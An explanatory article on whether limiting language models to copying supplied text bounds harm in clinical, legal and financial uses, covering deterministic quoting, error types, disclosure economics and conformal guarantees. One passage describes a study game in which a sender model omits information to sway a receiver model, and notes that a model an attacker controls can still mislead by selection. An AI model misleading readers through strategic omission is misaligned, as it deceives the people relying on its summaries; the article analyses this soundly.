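# Can limiting AI models to copying supplied text bound harm in medicine, law and finance?

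## What it means to restrict a model to supplied text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text piece by piece from patterns in the writing they were trained on. This process doesn't check sentences against a document, so a model can produce a drug dose that appears in no guideline or a ruling that no court issued. A lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, had relied on ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in that matter. By October 2026 the database contained 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill, a vendor that tracks it.

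One proposed remedy is to allow the model only to pick passages from a supplied set of documents, which the reader then sees word for word. The model cannot invent a dose or a ruling, because every word it shows comes from a document. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeLLM*, a study of software that answers doctors' questions from hospital guidelines, that constraining models in this way is more reliable than trying to make them better writers.

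The supplied text, or source, is the set of documents the model receives for a task, such as a patient record, a contract or the transcript of an earnings call. In extraction, the model's output consists only of passages copied word for word from the source. In free generation, the model writes in its own words, even when instructed to rely on the source. Most current products for searching documents use a form of free generation called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant passages and the model then writes an answer based on them.

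### Faithful to the source, and true

Limiting a model to copying supplied text can ensure only that its output is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the text, whether or not the text is true. For example, if a hospital record says that a patient has no known allergies but the patient is allergic to penicillin, a model that copies the entry produces a faithful but false output.

Supplied text is wrong often enough to matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that notes written by human clinicians contain on average at least one error and four omissions. Published guidelines can also go out of date. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a test of medical answers that include quotations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an outdated source can still fully support a claim.

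Designers concentrate on faithfulness to the supplied text partly because software can test it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) notes that a mechanical check can find conflicts between an answer and a fixed set of documents, but that identifying errors that go beyond those documents requires wider evidence or an expert's judgment.

The word "hallucination" is used in two senses. Ive and colleagues use it for content that the source does not support, which is the sense that matters for extraction, while Zhang and colleagues use it for factually incorrect statements. The copied allergy entry is a hallucination only in the second sense, so a product can be "hallucination-free" under the first definition while it repeats a dangerous mistake.

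### Five forms of restriction

Designers mean quite different things when they describe a model as restricted to its sources. The forms below run from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the model still writes | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to copy | The whole output | Nothing |
| Automatic match check | The whole output, quotations included | The quoted words occur in the source |
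| Verbatim quotations with commentary | The commentary, and a reference for each quotation | The quotations come straight from the source |
| Template filled with copied sentences | Headings and linking words | The sentences in the slots come straight from the source |
| Pointer selection | Line or sentence numbers | Every displayed word comes from the source |

A model that is only instructed to copy a passage still generates the text itself and can change words. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every clinical claim. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, compared with 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

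A match check enforces the request by rejecting any quotation that the software can't find in the source. Designers choose how strict the check is. The one in that study accepted exact matches, small formatting differences, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Of these, the ellipsis is the risky one, because a quotation can pass the check even if it omits a condition that limited the original statement.

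A match also does not establish that the quotation supports the sentence beside it. Claude Opus 5 supplied a matching quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the use of aspirin but did not mention the week. Another language model made these judgments, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample. When it searched the full guideline sections for the missing support, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. Still, a clinician who reads only the quotation cannot tell whether the guideline supports the claim elsewhere.

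### Deterministic quoting

Matt Yeung, who works at the medical device designer Invetech, described a way to take the copying out of the model's hands in April 2024. He named it deterministic quoting. It runs as follows:

1. Software cuts the documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each chunk a unique reference, for example the code and heading of an entry in a classification of diseases.
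2. A search step finds the chunks that bear on the question and passes them to the model with their references.
3. The model writes an answer. Where it wants to quote, it names the reference and adds its own copy of the passage.
4. Software discards that copy, looks up the reference in a database and inserts the original passage. If the reference matches nothing, the model has made it up and the quotation is invalid.
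5. The display shows the inserted passage on a blue background with a link to the source. The model's own commentary stays on white.

The text on blue reaches the reader without passing through the model, so the model cannot alter it, but the text on white has no such protection. In a small test of 60 cases, Yeung found no invented text in the blue boxes, and hallucinations in the surrounding prose fell from 12% with an ordinary system to 2%. The share of relevant quotations rose only from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one case. The data are private and Yeung calls the results preliminary, but they are what one would expect from the design, because the wording of each quotation comes from the lookup while the model still chooses what to quote.

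Yeung concedes that the model may choose an irrelevant passage. The developer Simon Willison, whose blog post *Deterministic Quoting* brought the technique to a wider audience, raised a more troublesome problem there: the model "may still pick misleading quotes". A misleading passage is often harder to spot than an irrelevant one because it looks like an answer, and the blue background makes it seem trustworthy.

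Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, presented a new commercial feature of the Claude models as a ready-made way to build what Yeung had described. The model writes claims and marks the places in the documents that support them, and software extracts the text from those places. In *Citations*, the documentation for the feature, Anthropic promised "valid pointers to the provided documents", meaning that each citation leads to a real location, but did not promise that every claim has a citation. In the November 2026 version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data fields to check each one for a value and a citation, because it guarantees neither.

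### Templates and pointers

A template leaves the model less of the answer to write. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a template-based system built for a competition in answering questions from patient records. The system first selects relevant sentences from the record. A model then drafts a short frame for the answer, and software inserts the sentences into it unchanged.

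A template's linking words can make accurate quotations misleading. In one example from Kovács and colleagues, the template reads "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", followed by three accurate sentences from the record. The first reports a ruptured aneurysm, which is a reason to operate. The third reports that the surgical wound is healing well. The operation caused that wound, so its healing cannot be the reason for the operation. Any clinician would notice this error, but might miss a false cause that was plausible. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that their templates may introduce inaccuracies "at the framing level". They also report that the competition's 75-word limit often required the model to condense the filled template, after which the wording was no longer verbatim.

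Pointer selection also removes the frame, so the reader sees nothing the model wrote. In the version that Ive and colleagues call LINES, software numbers the lines of a guideline, the model returns only line numbers, and ordinary code fetches and displays those lines. LINES did well when clinicians reviewed its answers.

The model still makes every decision about content, guided by the prompt. The LINES prompt tells the model to include a line when in doubt. An alternative prompt in the same study, which tells the model to copy the text itself, asks for the fewest lines that answer the question. Software does not enforce either preference about how much to include.

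The size of the unit also matters. Yeung's chunks are whole paragraphs, which keep a statement together with its qualifications but may make the answer hard to find. Lines in the study by Ive and colleagues average about ten words in the guidelines of one London hospital and about six in the national guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England. A sentence can therefore run over several lines, and a model can select the instruction but omit its exception.

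### What can go wrong in an answer

Four kinds of error recur in the research on these systems, and extraction deals with them very unequally.

- Hallucination is content in the output that the supplied text does not support. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) relays an example from three American physicians and researchers: a radiography report mentions chills and a cough, and the summary adds "fever".
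- Omission is relevant content of the supplied text that is missing from the output. In one test by Ive and colleagues, an answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, gave the core treatment in copied sentences and left out the stomach-protecting drug that the guideline pairs with it.
- Selection error is the choice of a passage that is irrelevant, outdated or contradicted elsewhere in the supplied text. An answer might copy a warfarin dose from last year's clinic letter although a later letter in the same record stops the drug.
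- Framing error is a false impression created by order, headings, emphasis or lost context, although every copied passage is accurate. The line "insulin twice daily", taken from a paragraph about the patient's mother, becomes one when it appears under "Current medication".

Properly enforced extraction rules out hallucination. The other three errors can occur even when the model invents no words. Clinical studies also grade errors by consequence. Asgari and colleagues count a hallucination or omission as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

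A system that quotes its sources exactly can still be mediocre at finding what to quote. Researchers usually score the choice of passages by precision, the share of selected content that is relevant, and recall, the share of relevant content that is selected. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a single score out of 100, known as F1, for a system that returns only verbatim excerpts from research papers. The paper's subtitle describes this as "hallucination-free question answering", which is accurate in the source-based sense, but the best method for choosing excerpts scored 53.6. Part of the shortfall reflects the difficulty of the task, since the annotators themselves found it hard to decide which sentences answered a query. The benchmark also has only 20 queries.

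### No invented text, no false impression, limited harm

Advocates of extraction often conflate three claims. One is that an output contains no invented text. This claim is about words, so software can verify it by comparing the output with the source, without any knowledge of medicine or law.

An output leaves a false impression if the reader comes to believe something false, which can happen even when every sentence is copied accurately. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examined how Google's AI Overview and the search engine Perplexity answer health questions. When asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures, the two services mentioned how rare the complications are for only 4% and 5% of queries. Another answer said that many patients choose a double mastectomy to avoid cancer returning, but omitted the cited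 page's point that for most patients the operation has no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery. Both services generate text freely, and the researchers judged the answers without testing what patients understood from them. But the problem was missing information, and a system that copied the same list of complications, or the same sentence about mastectomy, would omit the same information.

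The legal cases divide similarly. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Charlotin's database separates fabricated cases, false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases and reliance on overturned ones. Copying from a genuine collection of rulings would prevent the fabricated cases and false quotations, but a lawyer can still misrepresent a real case, or rely on an overturned one, while quoting it accurately.

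Harm depends on what happens after someone reads the output, so it can occur even when the model invents nothing and the reader understands the text. A doctor may correctly understand a copied allergy entry, for example, and the patient may still receive penicillin. An invented detail may also cause no harm because nobody acts on it. A bound on harm is a limit that harm cannot exceed, either in every case or with a stated probability. It would have to account for the accuracy of the source and the actions of the reader, and a rule about copying controls neither. This Week Health's *Hallucination-Free RAG*, a short notice of Yeung's article, is nonetheless subtitled "Making LLMs Safe for Healthcare". Yeung concludes more cautiously that developers have yet to demonstrate sufficient safety for some medical uses.

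## What copying guarantees and how much harm it leaves possible

The argument that a copying rule limits harm runs from words to consequences in four steps:

1. Every sentence of the output is in the source.
2. The source is accurate.
3. So the output is accurate.
4. So the harm that the output can cause is limited.

Software can enforce the rule that a model may only copy sentences from the supplied text. The accuracy of that text has to be assumed, and even if the people who wrote it made no mistakes, the output could still be inaccurate. No one can test whether copying bounds harm until harm is defined.

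### From copied sentences to accurate beliefs

The first step holds only if the software copies whole sentences, because a fragment can reverse the meaning of the original. Suppose one line of a scan report ends with "there is no sign of" and the next begins with "bleeding in the brain". A model that copies only the second line reproduces the text accurately but reports bleeding that the patient does not have.

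Copying whole sentences preserves any negation within them, but an extract can still omit other qualifications, which often appear elsewhere. "Give 10 mg daily" may come just before "Halve the dose in kidney failure". The date of a finding may appear only in the heading of a clinic letter. A correction may arrive days later, such as a laboratory's note that a positive biopsy belonged to someone else.

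Omitted text would not mislead a reader who only made deductions from true, self-contained sentences. Whatever follows logically from some of those sentences also follows from the full set, so the reader might miss some conclusions but would never reach a false one. Clinicians can't work that way. A doctor who reads "no known drug allergies" assumes that no later entry contradicts it, and prescribes on that assumption. Logicians call this kind of reasoning defeasible, because one more fact can overturn the conclusion. If the extract omits that fact, the doctor stays confident in a conclusion that the whole record would have overturned.

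Allergy records also show that a source can't be assumed to be accurate. NICE (2014) reports that over several decades clinicians have wrongly recorded many people as having, or not having, a drug allergy. According to the background to NICE's guideline on drug allergy, about 10% of the general population claim to be allergic to penicillin, but fewer than 10% of those who believe they are allergic actually are. If a record only repeats what such a patient reported, a faithful copy of it is probably false.

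Records can also contradict each other. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* compared primary care and hospital systems in Madrid and found more disagreement than an earlier study in which 15% of patients had conflicting entries. When two records of the same patient conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but a reader can't tell that from an exact copy of either one. Guidelines can conflict too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* examined 606 claims that an automatic checker had flagged as contradicting a guideline. In 87 of them, the mismatch came from a different source or a different version of the guideline.

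Knowing about an allergy does not always prevent harm either. Between 2005 and 2013, the National Reporting and Learning System received 18,079 reports of patient safety incidents involving drug allergy. These included six deaths and 13,071 near misses. NICE notes that in most of these incidents, staff prescribed, dispensed or gave a drug to a patient with a previously known allergy to it or to its class.

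### The worst that a selection can do

A definition of harm can include what readers do with an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, grades medical answers on whether they contain language that could plausibly lead to harm if a patient acted on it, such as treatment instructions, rather than on whether they are correct. But this method would not detect an omitted allergy entry, because it only checks for risky language in the answer.

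For extraction, harm can be defined as the extra loss when a reader acts on the extract instead of the whole source. The derivation that follows is original, although it borrows the idea of regret from decision theory. Let *S* be the set of sentences in the source and *E* an extract from it. Let *a(E)* be the action that a particular reader takes after reading the extract, and *a(S)* the action the same reader would take after reading everything. *L* is the loss from an action, given the patient's real condition. Then:

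harm(*E*) = *L(a(E))* − *L(a(S))*

Call an action reachable if some selection of source sentences would lead the reader to take it. Every extract is such a selection, so whatever the reader does in response is reachable by definition. It follows that:

harm(*E*) ≤ (largest loss among reachable actions) − *L(a(S))*

A model that generates freely can write any sentence, so in the worst case it can lead the reader to any available action. The ceiling on harm is then the loss from the worst available action minus *L(a(S))*. The actions that extraction can lead to are a subset of these, so its ceiling is never higher. It is lower only if no selection of sentences from the supplied text could prompt the worst action.

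This inequality holds for any model, however weak, and even for one that an attacker controls, provided that the software still enforces copying and adds no words of its own. If order or headings affect the reader, "selection" has to include every arrangement the software permits. The inequality does not measure how often bad selections occur.

The definition counts as harm only what the reader loses by not seeing the rest of the source. If the whole record is wrong, *a(S)* may be a terrible decision, and a perfect extract would lead to the same decision with a harm of zero. The definition also assumes that the reader would otherwise absorb the entire source, which a doctor with ten minutes and a 300-page record will not do. For that doctor, even an imperfect extract may reduce harm compared with skimming.

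Developers often give a model more documents to make its answers more complete. This can make a worse action reachable, and it never makes the worst reachable action less bad, because every earlier selection of sentences remains available. A source of 40 sentences allows more than a trillion selections, and each new sentence doubles that number.

### A worked example with penicillin

A hypothetical patient with an infection has two allergy entries in their record: "no known drug allergies", from 2019, and "anaphylaxis to penicillin", from 2024. Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can kill. The example uses illustrative losses: 1 if the doctor prescribes a slightly less suitable alternative antibiotic, 100 if the doctor prescribes penicillin, and 500 for an overdose that only an invented dose line could cause.

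| What the doctor sees | What the doctor does | Loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries | Prescribes the alternative | 1 | 0 |
| Only the 2024 entry | Prescribes the alternative | 1 | 0 |
| Only the 2019 entry | Prescribes penicillin | 100 | 99 |
| Neither entry, and assumes there is no allergy | Prescribes penicillin | 100 | 99 |
| An invented dose line | Gives an overdose | 500 | 499 |

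Two entries allow only four selections, so the worst extra loss under extraction is 99. Under free generation it is 499, and the model can also omit the 2024 entry.

In this example, extraction lowers the ceiling by about four-fifths, but that fraction depends entirely on the losses assigned. Anaphylaxis and an overdose can both be fatal, and if both were assigned a loss of 500, extraction would not lower the ceiling at all.

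The benefit also depends on what else is in the source. If the developer adds the hospital's list of drugs and their doses, the model could answer a question about one drug by copying the dose of another. Copying alone could then produce the overdose, and the ceiling under extraction would rise to 499. Designers can lower it again by making the model copy each dose together with the name of its drug. Likewise, if the model has to copy the two allergy entries together, it can't show the 2019 entry alone, although it can still leave out both.

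### Mandatory fields

With a mandatory field, software copies the current allergy entry (the 2024 entry in the example) into every output, whatever the model selects. The doctor then prescribes the alternative each time, and the worst extra loss in the example falls from 99 to 0.

Health services already have rules of this kind for people. NICE tells clinicians to record a patient's status as "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". For an allergy, they must add at least the drug, the reaction and its date. The status must also appear in every referral letter from a general practitioner and every hospital discharge letter. The International Patient Summary, a standard for exchanging health records, requires sections for allergies, medical problems and medications. According to HL7's *Empty Sections and Missing Data*, a system with no entry for one of these sections must give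 a reason, usually "unavailable" or "notasked".

These labels matter because without them a reader can't tell why information is missing. If an extract doesn't mention allergies, the patient may have none, nobody may have asked, or the model may have skipped the entry. Similarly, HL7 allows a system to leave optional data out of the International Patient Summary because none exist, the system isn't allowed to share them, or they aren't pertinent, and the reader sees the same gap in each case. A doctor who takes the gap to mean "no allergy" may prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient. The label "Unable to ascertain" would more likely prompt the doctor to ask the patient. NICE tells staff to confirm allergy status with the patient or family before prescribing any drug, which gives some protection even when the extract is misleading.

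The arithmetic assumes that the field is correct. If the 2024 reaction appears only in a letter and the allergy field still reads "none known", the software will display the wrong status every time, and doctors may be more likely to believe it because it is displayed prominently. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* describes how laboratory results and free-text notes can hold allergy information that never reaches the allergy section. It also cites studies in which 30–50% of allergy labels lacked details that doctors need to judge the risk.

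A completed allergy box can also disagree with the patient's medical notes. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites an oncology ward where 82.4% of drug charts had an allergy entry but only 68.8% of those entries matched the notes, so only about 57% of all the charts had a matching entry. In a general hospital in the same review, none of 117 allergy boxes was complete. NICE reviewed ways of documenting allergies, including mandatory reporting, and found that the evidence was generally of very low quality. A mandatory field stops the model from omitting an entry, but it is unclear how much harm this prevents in hospitals.

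Designers must also know in advance which facts need a field. Allergies and later decisions that overturn a legal ruling are obvious choices, but designers won't anticipate a warning that matters for only one patient or a clause that matters in only one contract. For those, they can at best use statistical methods to limit the probability of an omission.

### When a suspicious reader can undo an omission

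Grossman (1981), in the economics paper *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a very similar restriction, under which a seller may stay silent but cannot lie. In one example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have claimed more and charged a higher price. By the same logic, they should conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by staying silent and discloses the true number.

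The salesman in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) follows almost the same rule as extraction. He may report or conceal each piece of data about his product, but may not misreport any. Milgrom proves that the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase if the buyer is always self-interested and considers the salesman's motives when drawing conclusions. The buyer assumes any missing information is as unfavourable as possible, so the salesman does better by disclosing it.

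A doctor who read extracts this sceptically would assume that a missing allergy entry meant the patient had a dangerous allergy, and would prescribe the alternative antibiotic. The loss would be 1 instead of 100, and the omission would do no damage. The conditions for this result often do not hold with a summarizer.

The buyer must know that the seller has the information. Milgrom in effect assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A doctor who sees only the extract can't verify this, because an extract from which the model dropped an allergy entry looks the same as one from a record that never had the entry. Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer can't tell how much data the seller holds, but does not analyse it. In that case, a seller can hide bad news by appearing to have no information.

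There must also be room to disclose everything. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only a few of the observations, the salesman may report the most favourable ones. The sceptical buyer infers that the others are no better than the worst one reported, but does not learn what they are. Readers of a summary with a word limit are in a similar position, because being suspicious protects them from overconfidence but doesn't tell them what was left out.

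The theory also depends on a consistent motive. Every buyer prefers more apples, and every seller wants to seem to have more, so it is clear what "the worst" means. A model that summarizes hospital records gains nothing from the choice of drug, and its omissions can make either drug look safer than it is. A missing line might concern an allergy to penicillin or a kidney problem that makes the alternative dangerous, and a sceptical doctor can't guard against both by choosing one of the drugs. The model also doesn't lose a sale when the doctor is suspicious, so it has no reason to disclose more next time.

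Scepticism can also do harm. If doctors assumed an allergy whenever allergies weren't mentioned, many patients would needlessly receive other antibiotics, which NICE associates with antibiotic resistance and sometimes with poorer treatment. In practice, readers may not be suspicious enough of omissions, as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in an experiment.

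The economic models fit better when whoever controls the summarizer wants a particular decision, as a company might when its tool summarizes its own earnings call for investors. *Verification Required* (2026) sets up a game of this kind between two language models, in which the sender tries to influence the receiver's estimate of some private information and the receiver can check some of the sender's claims. The sender is penalized when a perfect check contradicts it, so lying is less attractive than omitting information. This incentive is built into the game, so it is not a finding about how models naturally behave. But a copying rule would give a company with something to hide much the same incentive.

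### Persuasion by honest selection

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selection can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows how it works. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

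The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge reasons correctly and hears no false reports, yet half of the people convicted are innocent. The verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone without any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits.

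A summarizer's instructions can play the role of the investigation, because someone decides before seeing a particular case which kinds of passages the reader will see. For example, an insurer could choose which parts of medical records its claims reviewers see. Every passage would be genuine, but the selection could still lead reviewers to refuse more borderline claims.

This kind of influence is limited because a rational reader's beliefs must be right on average, so the prosecutor can't make the judge think that more than 30% of defendants are guilty overall. The prosecutor still gains because a verdict is all-or-nothing and requires only enough evidence to reach a threshold. The decision to prescribe a drug often depends on a threshold too. But the limit on influence assumes that the reader knows the selection rule. A doctor who doesn't know what the summarizer tends to leave out can't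 correct for it, and may be wrong even on average.

### Easier checking under the same ceiling

Defenders of extraction can reasonably reply that people should catch more of the errors in copied text because it is easier to trace and audit. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured how long 31 online workers took to check whether citations supported the sentences in an answer. The answers covered 480 questions, some of them medical, and most came from GPT-4, now an old model. Rewording the quotations increased the checking time by more than 40%, and some of the freer answers took up to three times as long to check. With an exact quotation, the reader only needs to make sure that it isn't out of context.

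Automatic checks of free text are also much less reliable than a search for matching words. In the audit of cardiology answers, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* found that 235 of the 606 flagged claims (39%) were the checker's mistakes. Two independent checkers agreed on only 74.2% of claims.

The drawback is that quotations can make answers clumsy. Workers in the study by Worledge and colleagues rated answers built from quotations as less useful than more freely worded ones. When asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system produced nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger. A reader who gives up halfway through such an answer can miss something important in the rest of it.

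More importantly, these checks mostly concern what an answer includes. Worledge and colleagues timed people as they verified the sentences in an answer, but did not ask them to find what it had left out. A link from the 2019 allergy entry to its place in the record confirms that the entry is genuine, but the doctor will discover the 2024 entry only by reading on or if the display groups related entries.

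Software can look for misleading omissions, but that requires the kind of fallible judgment about meaning that extraction was meant to avoid. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) trained a model to compare the impression left by a news preview with that left by the full context. A similar tool could compare an extract with the whole record and flag cases in which a doctor might act differently after reading the whole record.

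Better checking makes harm less frequent but doesn't change the worst case. Suppose, using invented rates, that an extraction tool omits the 2024 entry in 2% of outputs, and the doctor then prescribes penicillin. Suppose also that a free-generation tool omits the entry in 1% of outputs and causes an overdose in another 0.1%. The average extra loss is 1.98 for extraction and about 1.49 for free generation, so extraction does more harm on average despite its lower worst-case loss. If easier tracing lets doctors catch half of the omissions in the extracts, extraction's average falls to 0.99, and it does less harm on average unless doctors also catch enough of the other tool's errors. A patient whose doctor misses the omission still receives penicillin, and the extra loss is still 99.

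## Statistical guarantees that important sentences are kept

That comparison used invented omission rates. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, lets a developer choose a failure rate in advance and keep a model within it. The method works with any model, good or bad, because it relies only on the scores the model gave to past examples with known answers.

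### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model scores each possible diagnosis by how badly it fits a patient, so lower scores mean a better fit. The developer runs it on 99 past patients whose true diagnosis doctors have established, and records the score of each true diagnosis. If the 90th lowest of these scores is 0.7, the software lists every diagnosis that scores 0.7 or less for a new patient. This list has at least a 90% probability of containing the true diagnosis.

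The argument assumes that the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. If so, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places put the diagnosis on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model gives many true diagnoses bad scores, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

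### Conformal Importance Summarization

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied the method to extraction. Their system, Conformal Importance Summarization, needs a set of *n* calibration documents in which someone has labelled the important sentences. A language model then scores every sentence from 0 to 1 for importance. The developer chooses β, the share of important sentences that an extract must keep, and α, the share of documents that may fall short of β. The rest is mechanical:

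1. For each calibration document, software finds the highest threshold that still keeps at least a share β of the important sentences. This is the document's score, *S*.
2. It sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋-th smallest as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above the cut-off.

If a document has five important sentences, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and β is 0.8, the extract must keep four. The highest score threshold that keeps four is 0.6, so *S* is 0.6. A low *S* means the model scored important sentences in that document too low.

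Kuwahara and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable documents,

1 − α ≤ P(the extract keeps at least β of the important sentences) < 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

Raising the threshold can only remove sentences, so the new extract keeps enough of the important ones exactly when the new document's *S* is at or above the cut-off. That *S* is unknown because nobody has labelled the new document. But by exchangeability, when it is ranked with the *n* calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places. If the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest calibration score, the new *S* falls below it in *k* of those places, so the probability of failure is *k*/(*n* + 1). Choosing *k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋ keeps this at or below α.

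With nine calibration documents and α = 0.2, *k* is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the cut-off is the second-lowest score. Suppose the nine scores are 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. The software then keeps every sentence that scores at least 0.30. The nine scores create ten intervals, and the new document's *S* is equally likely to fall in any of them. The extract fails only if *S* falls in the lowest two, below 0.30, so it succeeds with a probability of 80%.

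Kuwahara and colleagues used 100 calibration documents. With α = 0.1, the theorem puts the probability of success between 0.90 and about 0.91.

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes many labelled documents, because the theorem requires the permitted failure rate, α, to be at least 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration documents. A hundred documents can't guarantee a rate below about 1%, and guaranteeing one in a thousand would take at least 999. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital would normally calibrate only once, so its own failure rate could be higher. In tests on earnings calls with a target success rate of 80%, the average was 80% or slightly more, but the standard deviation between calibration sets was 4 percentage points with 100 documents and 8 points with 25.

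### The cost in length

Keeping the whole document always meets the target, so any scorer can meet it if the extract is long enough. The useful measure is therefore how much text the software can remove while still meeting the target. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best scorers in the study, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

| Documents | Average length in sentences | Labelled important | Removed |
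|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 46 | 10% | 37% |
| Customer service dialogues | 26 | 27% | 49% |
| Doctor-patient dialogues | 6 | 81% | 14% |

An investor would still read about 29 of the 46 sentences in an average earnings call, although experts marked only four or five as important. The doctor-patient dialogues can't be shortened much because the labels mark most of the text as important. They are also very short, even though each "sentence" combines a doctor's question with the patient's answers. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a health record can exceed 200,000 words, but they tested nothing close to that length.

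The guarantee accounts for part of this length. When asked directly to pick the important sentences, GPT-4o mini produced extracts shorter than the calibrated ones at the same recall, but the developer could not choose what that recall would be.

Kuwahara and colleagues tested direct prompting by giving models ten labelled examples and telling them to write summaries that retained at least a share β of the important information in earnings calls. Only 55–70% of the summaries did so, against a goal of 80%. They also tried extracting sentences first and then having a model rewrite the extract more concisely. The rewritten extracts did much better than directly prompted summaries of similar length, but met the target less often than the extracts alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rewritten text, because the theorem applies only to the choice of sentences. GPT-4o mini judged whether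 the rewritten text had retained each sentence, so these comparisons are rougher than those between extracts.

### Shorter extracts from better scores

Conformal Relevance, a later method from some of the same researchers, keeps the calibration step and improves the scores. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written descriptions of importance with labelled examples. The model scores each sentence four times, each time with examples chosen in a different way, and the software averages the results. Averaging helps when the four scorings underrate different sentences, because a high score from one can offset a low score from another.

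The team tested this on seven tasks, with 150–440 labelled examples for each, and the success rate was always within one percentage point of the target. They report that the method kept up to about 50% less text than hand-written prompts for the same coverage. The legal and medical results below show the share of text removed with β = 0.8.

| Task | Old prompt, α = 0.2 | New method, α = 0.2 | Old prompt, α = 0.05 | New method, α = 0.05 |
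|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses relevant to a statement about a confidentiality agreement | 84.9% | 94.0% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Evidence in reports of clinical trials | 75.5% | 80.3% | 30.5% | 16.8% |
| Relevant sentences in answers to medical questions | 30.0% | 51.5% | 4.2% | 35.2% |
| Personal details in medical notes | 71.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% | 61.6% |

At α = 0.2, where one extract in five may miss the target, a lawyer would read about five of the 84 clauses in an average contract, instead of 13. If the miss rate is reduced to one in 20, the lawyer would have to read about 56. On the clinical trial reports, the new method did worse than the old prompt at the stricter setting until the researchers added a fuller description of the task.

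Only two or three clauses in a confidentiality agreement bear on a typical statement. Keeping at least 80% of four or fewer clauses means keeping all of them, so the guarantee is stricter here than β suggests. However, Huang and colleagues dropped the cases in which the agreement did not address the statement, so the experiment does not show how much irrelevant text the method would return when no clause is relevant. A lawyer who asks whether a contract restricts something doesn't know in advance whether it has a relevant clause.

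These lengths come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that newer ones outperform. With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the new method's average precision in ranking sentences from earnings calls rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Better ranking should allow shorter extracts, but Huang and colleagues report lengths only for the older model.

### From coverage to harm

A coverage guarantee bounds harm under three conditions. The labels must mark every sentence that could change the reader's decision. A reader who sees all of those sentences must act as they would after reading the whole source. And β must be 1. The extra loss from reading the extract instead of the source is then zero in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases, so the average extra loss is at most α times the largest possible extra loss. In the penicillin example, where the largest extra loss is 99, setting α = 0.05 limits the average to 4.95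 per patient.

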